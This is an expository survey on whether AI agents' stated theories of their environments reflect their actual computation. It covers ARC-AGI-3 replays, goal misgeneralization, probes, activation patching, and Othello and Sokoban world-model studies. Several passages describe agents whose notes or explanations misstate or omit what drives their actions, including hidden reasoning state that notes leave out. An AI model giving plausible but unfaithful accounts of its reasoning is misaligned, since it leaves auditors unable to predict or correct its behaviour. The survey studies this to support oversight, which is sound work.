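# Whether agents' stated theories of their world are faithful to their computation

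## What would make an agent's stated theory of its world faithful?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. An *interactive learner* is an agent that starts without knowing the rules of its environment and finds out how it works by acting and observing the results, much as a person might learn a video game without the manual. Researchers often study such learners in games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based grid games with no instructions or stated objective, so the player has to infer both how each game works and what counts as winning.

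Many of these agents run on large language models and can use words or program code to explain what they have learned about how their environment works. Such an explanation is a *stated theory*. People who oversee an agent would like to treat its theory as a description of what the agent computes when it chooses its actions, but the theory may read well without describing that computation.

An agent that plans needs some way to predict what its actions will do, and whatever in the agent makes those predictions is its *world model*. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them first. They also say that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should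 predict. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, define it as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broader definition, in which a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, and even a policy (the mapping from what an agent has seen to what it does next) can contain a world model implicitly. The broader definition is more useful here because some agents keep their world model inside a neural network and others write it down.

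There is some reason to expect that a capable agent has a world model that its theory could describe. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof covers environments whose full state the agent can see, and it does not show how the network stores the information or when it uses it.

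A neural network's world model is encoded in numbers, not sentences. The network turns an input into an action through many layers of arithmetic, using weights, which are fixed numbers set by training. The vectors it computes along the way are its *activations*. A language model can also write out reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is output, like the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes the activations correctly.

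### The key and the tile

In a constructed example, two agents have learned the same small game by trial and error. Each level contains a locked door and a key, and the game's code opens the door for a player who holds the key. In every training level, a yellow tile lies beside the key, and the player picks up the key automatically on stepping onto that tile. The first agent's network tracks whether the agent holds the key, while the second's tracks whether the agent has stepped on a yellow tile. Each agent heads for the door once its network registers that condition. During training, both conditions are always met at the same step, so the agents make the same moves. When somebody asks how the game works, both answer, "The door opens when I hold the key."

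A designer then builds a level with the key on bare floor in the west corner and the yellow tile by itself in the east corner. The first agent walks west, takes the key and opens the door. The second walks east, steps on the tile, goes to the door and can't open it. The second agent's answer was true of the game, but it had never described what guided the agent's behavior.

If a language model states something true about its world but does not use it, the statement probably came from ordinary text, which often mentions keys that open doors. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the records of language-model agents playing ARC-AGI-3, between 7.3% and 11.3% of the game mechanisms, depending on the system, had been correctly recognised before they first operated. Such guesses from prior knowledge are useful to a player, but they also mean that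 a correct statement need not reflect anything the agent learned by acting.

Cues have coincided in real experiments as they do in the example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. In another experiment, the coin that earned the reward always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Both "move right" and "move to the tall wall" fitted this behaviour, and the team needed further experiments to favour the first. These agents stated no theories, and the experiments concerned what they pursued, not which rules they had learned. But anyone who had watched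 only the training runs and written "it goes for the coin" would have been in the same position as someone who believes the second agent's answer about the key.

Moving the tile away from the key is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input, a written text or an activation, made to test whether behaviour changes as a theory predicts. Researchers can also look inside the network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given variable from another model's activations. To build a probe for "holds the key", they train it to distinguish activations recorded when the agent holds the key from those recorded when it does not. On the training levels, this probe could be right every time on the second agent by reading the tile quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic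 Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

That is why researchers follow probes with interventions. In activation patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes step by step, they replace the activations at one layer, run the rest of the computation, and see how the output changes. In the key game, they could copy activations from a run in which the agent has the key into one in which it doesn't, and see whether the agent turns toward the door. The copied activations must come from a level without the tile, because otherwise the tile could again explain the result.

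### Accurate, predictive, faithful

We can ask three separate questions about the sentence about the key, namely whether it is true of the environment, whether it predicts what the agent will do, and whether it describes the computation that produces the agent's behaviour. A theory is *accurate* if it is true of the environment and *faithful* if it describes that computation. The table adds two more invented agents to the original pair.

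| The agent computes with | It states that the door opens when | Accurate? | Predicts its moves with key and tile apart? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding the key | it holds the key | yes | yes | yes |
| having stepped on the tile | it holds the key | yes | no | no |
| having stepped on the tile | it has stepped on the tile | no | yes | yes |
| the key being gone from the floor | it holds the key | yes | yes | not strictly |

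The agent in the third row has a false theory and reports it correctly, so an auditor who reads the theory can tell how the agent will fail. False theories are fairly common in practice, and an agent can still win with one. In 119 successful runs by language-model agents, Liu and colleagues counted 593 times that an agent accepted a wrong conclusion about a mechanism. They saw a later correction for 451 of these but none for the other 142. Accuracy and success can also compete, because an agent can't use the same step to check a belief and to work on the task. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), which studies agents that plan from a list of stored beliefs, scores the two separately for this reason.

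The last row shows that a theory can predict an agent's moves without describing its computation. In this game only the player can take the key, so "I hold the key" and "the key is gone from the floor" are always true or false together. The stated theory therefore predicts every move in every possible level, even though the agent computes something else. A version of the game with a thief would reveal the difference. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a case with higher stakes. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. Because race correlates with both in the data, an explanation based on race could match a model's predictions fairly well and still be wrong about what the model calculates. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries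 of predictions" rather than "explanations."

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two standards behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there. A one-sentence theory gives no layer-by-layer values, so the second definition fits it only loosely. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also doubt that layers are the natural units, since a single piece of computation can spread over several. But the theory does include one intermediate quantity, whether the agent has the key, so it can still be right or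 wrong about whether the agent computes that quantity and acts on it. From here on, "faithful" without a qualifier means explanatorily faithful.

An auditor has reason to care about the last row even though the predictions are perfect. Auditors mostly worry about situations that nobody has tried yet, and in those situations a match with past behaviour is weak evidence unless the mechanism matches too. If the game will never change, the last row doesn't seem to matter.

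Rudin distinguishes explanations of how a model works from explanations of how the world works. An agent's statement that "the door opens when I hold the key" is, on its face, about the door. It becomes a claim about the agent only when someone reads it as the rule the agent follows. Checking the statement against the game can show whether it is true of the door, but it reveals little about whether the agent follows that rule.

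### Why a convincing theory is not enough

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction that much of the later literature uses. An explanation is *plausible* if humans find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about a defendant along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

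They also argue that human judges should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and will make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility so that it doesn't depend on whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

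In the key game, plausibility is a misleading guide to faithfulness. "The door opens when I hold the key" sounds sensible, and "the door opens after I step on a yellow tile" sounds like a mistake, so a reader who judges by plausibility will believe the second agent in the table and doubt the third. Language models make this problem worse because they write so well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations that such models give of their own decisions as highly plausible and questionably faithful, and cites studies in which people often found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

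### Executed, consulted and reported theories

How a theory could be unfaithful depends on what the agent does with it. A theory is *executed* when a planner runs it to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that works this way. A language model writes a Python program that imitates the game and revises it until its predictions match every transition observed. The system then searches for a plan inside the program. If the program contains a line that opens the door when the player has the key, the plan depends on that line. The program may still be unfaithful in what it leaves out. The agent can check the program against each move, but it is never told the win condition and has to infer what to aim for from sparse feedback.

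An agent may also keep a written version of its theory alongside the version it runs. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) keeps its hypotheses in a natural-language rulebook, which a language model compiles into code for prediction and planning. People will want to read the rulebook, but the planner runs the code, so the rulebook is faithful only to the extent that the code preserves its meaning.

A *consulted* theory is one that the agent wrote earlier and can read while it chooses. The exploring agent in *One Life to Learn* (2025), for example, keeps and refines a running summary of what it understands about the world's rules. A theory stated in a chain of thought is also consulted, since those words are in the model's input when it computes the action. But the network may not use everything in its input. The obvious way to test whether the text affects the action is to change "key" to "tile"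 in the agent's notes and see whether it walks somewhere else.

A *reported* theory is one that the agent gives only when asked. The agent has already acted, so the statement cannot have caused the action, and editing the statement would not test whether it is faithful. Its faithfulness depends on whether it draws on the same internal state that produced the action. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it does. They argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached the decision. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The tile agent's answer is a reported theory, and the agent could have produced it from general knowledge of doors alone.

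### What an auditor wants from a summary

An agent's stated theory is a summary short enough for a person to hold in mind, and a faithful one helps an auditor make predictions about levels that nobody has run. An auditor here is a person who has to judge what an agent will do and whether to allow it. In principle, the auditor could inspect the complete computation instead, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know every weight of a network, can measure every activation exactly, and still do not understand how it does what it does. The record of the agent's actions is easier to read but ambiguous. Liu and colleagues note that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake.

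An agent's stated theory will omit things. Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would just be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, and that a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not for others. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes omissions from falsehoods. Some definitions of faithfulness penalise an explanation for missing a factor the model relies on, while others penalise it for naming a factor the model ignores. The first agent's sentence leaves out how the agent finds its way to the door, but this does not make the sentence false. The tile agent's sentence both misses a factor the agent relies on and names one it ignores.

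People often leave out details when they explain a game. Liu and colleagues recorded players thinking aloud, and in 72 of 144 sessions players gave the gist of a mechanism without all its conditions, timing or magnitudes. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path but didn't mention the delay in its movement. The player planned to lead the enemy on a detour, and the description was good enough for that. Only 17 of the 119 successful language-model runs contained such descriptions. In one successful run, the agent recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates with a round trip of eight valid moves.

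A summary can also omit so much that it is useless. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of which parts of a dog photograph an image classifier uses, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps may be right about which parts the network uses, but neither shows how it uses them. How much a theory may omit therefore depends on the prediction the auditor needs from it. A theory that omits the yellow tile can still give the needed predictions for the first agent, but not for the second.

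## How do agents form and revise theories of an unfamiliar environment?

A player who opens an ARC-AGI-3 game, human or machine, sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out what each of these does. The designers kept letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games so that players could not read the rules off the screen. The official instructions for language models in *ARC-AGI-3* begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explain only how to reply. Each game has several levels, of which the first is an easy introduction and the later ones require players to combine what they have learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

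The idea of a player that learns a theory of a game and plans with it predates the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), by Tsividis and others, proposed a theory-based version of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, credits that work as an inspiration for the benchmark's scoring, which counts the actions a player needs to complete each level.

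### From a first move to a plan

In the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82, the player has a container and some paint and must recreate a target shown in the top-left corner. One key turns the container and another applies the paint. An agent learning this game repeatedly acts, observes, proposes a rule, tests and revises it, stores it, and plans with it. Its written theory could influence the next action at any of these steps, but the network could also carry out nearly all of them without using the text.

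The agent's first move can't come from a theory learned in this game, because the agent hasn't seen anything happen yet. It may still write down a guess based on general knowledge. That guess can affect which move seems worth trying, or the network can ignore it and press a key it tends to press.

After the move, the game returns a new frame, and the agent describes what has changed, for instance that the container has turned. The model's input for the next step includes both this description and the frame. If the network works directly from the frame's cells, the accuracy of the description doesn't affect how well the agent plays.

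To propose a rule, the agent has to generalize from one event to a claim that helps it win. "This key turns the container" is a start, but a theory it could play from would be "The way the container faces decides where the paint goes, so I should turn it before I apply the paint." If the agent writes this in its chain of thought before it picks a key, the network can use the sentence when it computes the choice, though it might make the same choice without it.

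A good test of two rules is a move for which they predict different results. An agent's written reasoning is most likely to influence its actions when it proposes such a test, because the agent may have no other reason to make that move. But an agent can also announce a test and then make a move it would have made anyway. Some agents check their predictions in code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a set-up in which the model could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a script that compared its predictions with what it observed.

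When a prediction fails, the agent should revise its written rule. If it plays from that rule, the revision will change its moves. But the agent could also revise the rule and play as before, or change how it plays without revising the rule.

The agent then stores the rule. In the official test, the model's entire reply is added to its input on the next turn, so any theory in the reply is available to the network, which may or may not use it.

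Finally, the agent plans. Astra's notes for a game called s5i5 include the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order the model meant to make them. If the model's next moves match this line, it may have read them from its notes or worked them out again from the grid. In an agent like Twin, the planner runs the theory as code, so the plan has to depend on the theory.

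A designer can require an agent to state a theory before it plans, but this doesn't ensure that the theory makes sense. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) describes a small language-model agent with separate phases for exploring, verifying and planning. Its planning step takes no action if the hypothesis field is empty, but a nonsensical theory would pass this check.

### What the agent remembers

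A language model starts each turn with only what the surrounding program puts into its input. This program, called a *harness*, sends the game's frames to the model and the model's moves to the game. It also determines how much of the past the model can see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol produced before each move. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI ran the games again with a harness that kept the private reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much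 text.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores come from a standard set-up without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between models fair. But the experiment shows that a model's visible notes can leave out a lot of what it needs for its next move.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to carry forward, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning state between requests. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize can read the notes but not the preserved reasoning state. The second harness also condenses long conversations, so the hidden state may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone auditing Astra from its notes should assume that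 they leave out some of the information it uses to play.

Memory also preserves mistakes. Suppose an agent in the key game writes "I have the key" while the key is still on the floor. This claim about the current state of the game is false, though the agent's rule that keys open doors may be correct. On the next turn, the model's input contains both the sentence and a frame that contradicts it. If the model relies on the sentence, it walks to the door, and the door stays shut. The agent may then conclude that keys don't open doors, giving up a true rule because of a false belief about where the key is. It writes that conclusion down as well, and its later notes build on both errors. If the harness deletes the early frames or replaces them with a summary, the agent loses the evidence against its original mistake but keeps the mistake, because it has copied it into newer notes.

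*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a similar problem in language agents that plan by imagining the results of their actions. State information the model makes up can become part of its world model and keep affecting its decisions. The paper adds a second, much smaller model that learns how the environment changes. This model outlines a plan, and the system keeps the language model's imagined steps consistent with the small model's predictions. This improved success rates and reduced the spread of made-up states in four sets of planning problems. Those problems are structured as graphs, so it is unclear how much the method would help in games whose rules the agent has yet to discover.

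### Where the loop broke in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published a few months after the benchmark launched in March 2026, examines where models go wrong in 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Each replay records the model's actions and written reasoning. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for every public game, then had coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) compare the models' reasoning with it and identify failures, first within each game and then across games and models. A person checked the findings. The study gives examples of three failure patterns but no counts, so its claim that one pattern dominated rests on the analysts' judgement.

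Most often, a model learned what an action did but not what it was for. By the fourth step of the game cd82, Opus knew which key turned the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never worked out how to combine them to recreate the target. In cn04, it had found by step 23 that turning a shape and then placing it worked. By step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and watching a row at the top of the screen that it mistook for a sign of progress.

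The models also mistook new games for old ones. In ls20, the player moves around a map and must transform a symbol until it matches another, but GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout. Elsewhere the models wrote about Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many others. A familiar name may help an agent form a first guess, but in these runs the models based a theory of the entire game on a visual resemblance and wasted actions testing it.

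In the remaining pattern, an agent won a level without learning the game. The clearest case is Opus's run in ka59, a game with two characters and two targets. Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions with the false theory that a click teleports the active character. ARC Prize describes the second character as switchable, which may explain the mistake. If a click switches control to the other character, the active character will seem to have jumped across the board. The first level could be won with the wrong theory, so anyone who saw only the result would have thought that Opus understood the game.

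The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, so a theory about teleporting didn't help. Opus didn't reconsider why it had won the first level. Its mistaken theory became a fixed rule, "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

Opus also went wrong after forming a correct theory of the first level. In ar25, it identified by the fourth step that movements were mirrored, and it cleared the level. In the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the player could move the mirror's axis, but it then adopted rules about punching holes and needing a flip, neither of which exists in the game. ARC Prize concludes that early progress is a noisy sign of comprehension and that a model needs to check why it won a level before applying its theory to the next.

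### What a score says about understanding

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the standard tests, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For each level, the benchmark divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels also count for more, so winning only the first level, as happened in ka59, adds very little. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed fewer than one level in a hundred.

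The replay study describes an earlier generation of models, and scores have risen sharply since. OpenAI reported an official score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning state. In the second harness, at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model that plays this well probably has a good world model of these games in some form, but its notes may not describe that world model correctly.

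Agents can also win without any theory. The winner of the benchmark's 2025 preview competition was a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions, and ARC Prize acknowledged that players could get through some of the preview games by brute force. The full benchmark's designers accept that luck will sometimes win a first level, and they put the chance that random play wins the opening level of ls20 at 1 in 355. They tried to rule out luck on later levels by requiring that a million steps of random play fail to complete them. They also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show why they don't rank models by those games.

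Liew, an independent researcher, makes the stronger but doubtful claim that trivial strategies can pass all 25 public games. Liew says that one blind action wins ten of them and that 100 clicks on the same cell win ka59. But Liew also reports a software fault that makes 18 of the games register a win, because a click without coordinates causes an error that the game library misreads as success. This fault may explain many of the one-action wins, since Liew's own random player won none of the 25 games with 200 actions in each, which would be surprising if one ordinary action could win ten of them. The ka59 result, if genuine, probably concerns the first level and would fit ARC Prize's description of that level as forgiving.

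### What a replay leaves open

An agent can win a level with a wrong theory, so an auditor can't infer from the score which theory it held. With the replays, the analysts could compare what a model wrote with how the game works and with what the model did next. But GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysts used separate runs in an "analysis mode", which is meant to draw out fuller descriptions of how the model interprets the game and decides what to try. These runs don't count toward the official score.

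This makes it hard to use GPT-5.5's stated theories to explain its score. Asking a model to describe the game may change how it plays, and even if it doesn't, the theories come from different runs than the score. This also weakens ARC Prize's comparison of the two models, in which Opus settles on a wrong theory and GPT-5.5 considers many theories without committing to one. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Pong and other games. GPT-5.5 may generate more hypotheses than Opus, but it was also the only one of the two run in a mode designed to elicit them. The Opus replays don't have this problem, but they show public games, and both models' headline scores come from a different set that the foundation keeps private.

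Even when the reasoning and the actions come from the same run, the analysts can see only text and moves. In ar25, Opus wrote down the right idea about the movable axis and then didn't play by it. The replay fits two explanations. The network may never have used that sentence to choose a move, which would make the statement unfaithful from the start. Or it may have used the sentence for a while before other text displaced it, in which case the statement may have been faithful when the model wrote it.

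The ka59 run gives somewhat better evidence because the theory was wrong. Many computations can lead to good moves, but few would lead a player to click on targets in a level that calls for pushing. If Opus spent the second level doing that, as ARC Prize's account implies, the stated theory and the clicks were probably connected. The theory may have guided the clicks, or the network may have settled on clicking first and then written the theory to describe it. To find out, someone could edit Opus's notes at the start of the level so that they describe the click correctly, and see whether the model stops clicking on targets. If it didn't stop, the rule it was following would have to be somewhere other than the notes, and researchers could look for it in the network's activations.

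## How can researchers find the world model that an agent computes with?

To find a rule in a network's activations, researchers must first guess which quantity the network tracks and then train a probe to read it. For the key game, they would train the probe on most of the recorded activations and test it on the rest, because a probe that has only memorised its training examples will fail on new ones.

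The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "has the key" if the total passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns, but it may also compute the answer itself. For example, if the agent's activations only preserve a list of its past moves, a powerful probe could learn to compute from that list whether the agent crossed the key's square, even though the agent's network never computes this.

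Controls help researchers detect this problem. In a control task, they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random "yes" or "no" for each square the agent can stand on. If the probe learns these labels just as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Researchers also train probes on a network with random weights, to see whether training created the information, and on the raw input, to see whether the network added anything to the information on the screen.

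Even a variable that passes all of these controls may have no effect on what the agent does, so researchers also need interventions.

### The Othello board

The best-known case comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as E3, and did not include the board or the rules. The model's first choice for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorised games could not explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that open on C5, one of the four possible first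 moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On the untrained network its error rate stayed above 25%, so the probe was probably not computing the board by itself.

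To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average, it made 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edit also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. These boards never came up in training, so the network must have some general way to compute legal moves from a board.

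Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could then change a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of a single vector to the activations at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits. They warn researchers against projecting their own preconceptions onto a network, since "black" and "white" had seemed the sensible categories.

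Even this board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. A circuit might check only whether an empty square has certain discs around it. Edits to the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network may use both the board and these simpler circuits.

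*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models also recovered the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy. But all of these models learned from game records and never had to act. Predicting every legal move requires information about most of the board, whereas an agent trained on rewards needs information only about what affects its reward. A comment on the LessWrong post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world* gives the example of a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn. The best possible agent would learn only to press the button.

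### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a better test for such an agent because the player has to think ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, can't pull a box back, and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards over 250 million steps. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of activations for each square, and updates this memory three times before each move.

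Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent planned square by square. They trained one set of linear probes to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to read the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. In both cases the answer could also be "never". The labels came from what the agent did later in the same game. A probe that took the activations for a single square as input had only 160 parameters, too few to do much planning itself, but it still did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

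This could also happen without planning, because an agent with fixed habits is predictable and a probe might only be detecting the habit. Bush and colleagues therefore looked at how the decoded moves changed as the network computed. In one level, the probe first decoded an obvious route for a box, then a longer one after the obvious route proved impossible. In others, the route grew forward from a box or backward from a target. By editing the activations that represented the plan, they could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen.

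The probes and edits together are much better evidence than the probes alone that the agent uses what the researchers decoded. But the probes decode plans rather than rules. A map of arrows shows where the agent is going to push a box and can show that it has given up on a blocked route. It doesn't show how the network determined that the route was blocked, which is what a stated theory such as "a box in a corner is stuck" would be about.

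### Learned simulators

Some agents have a separate component that predicts what happens next. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS, which learns to simulate Atari games and then trains an agent inside the simulation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, a simulator with a different design, on Breakout and Pong. The probes estimated quantities such as the ball's position. Zhang scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

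In Breakout, the best linear probe on IRIS scored 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position. The same kind of probe scored below zero on raw pixels, on a random network and with shuffled labels, so IRIS appears to have made the ball's position easier to read. The probes for the paddle and the score reached over 0.99, but this is weaker evidence because probes on raw pixels did almost as well. For the ball's horizontal position, a probe on the part of IRIS that compresses each image already scored 0.83, and the part that predicts the next image added only 0.02. Zhang acknowledges that probes of single frames may miss what IRIS has learned about change over time, which would include most of a game's rules.

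Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations in the direction that the probe associated with each quantity. Larger pushes changed the simulator's predictions more, and Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these quantities. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether they changed in the right way, for instance by showing the ball further to the right. A big enough push in almost any direction might disturb the predictions, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The experiment also tested only the simulator, and the agent trained inside it may have learned to rely on other things.

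### A language model's map of a grid

Agents that state theories in words usually run on language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a world model in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model grids drawn in text, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. In the prompt, they explained the symbols and asked the model to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time.

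The model could see the whole grid and had no rules to discover. Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model retraced its steps and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made similar mistakes, so the researchers left exploration out of the study. The study therefore shows how a model represents a world described to it, which may differ from how an agent represents a world it has learned by exploring.

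Arghal and colleagues gave their probe activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and it predicted what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produced what they call a cognitive map. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of cells right, and a linear one got 39.1%. They infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could also explain the gap. The linear probe can only add a score based on the activations to a score based on the coordinates, so it cannot represent that the goal is in different cells on different grids, however simply the model encodes the goal's position. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each Othello square its own weights.

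The decoded maps were coarse. They nearly always marked the true cells of the agent and the goal, but they often marked neighbouring cells too, and they were less accurate for walls. The single most likely cell for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, but a separate probe for plans identified the next move more often, 66.5% of the time compared with 41.5% before the reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results, though only 7.3% of five-move sequences were entirely correct. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid toward its next action. If so, researchers' findings will depend on whether they probe the model before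 or after it reasons.

### Mistakes on the agent's own map

Arghal and colleagues next asked whether the model acted on the decoded map. They calculated the best moves on the true grid and on the map, and report that these agreed in about 84% of cases. (They also define this figure as the share of the model's moves that were optimal on both grids, but that can't be right, since only 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map.)

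The decoded map can also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, but the decoded map puts it one row higher. Moving up is then a mistake on the true grid but a sensible move on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues call the share of mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map "recovery". It averaged 57.9%, and they conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

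Recovery leaves out the opposite case, in which a move is right on the true grid and wrong on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues report this separately, and the two measures together give a rough breakdown of all the model's moves:

| The move was optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| both the true grid and the decoded map | 89% | 66% |
| the true grid only | 9% | 13% |
| the decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
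| neither | 1% | 8% |

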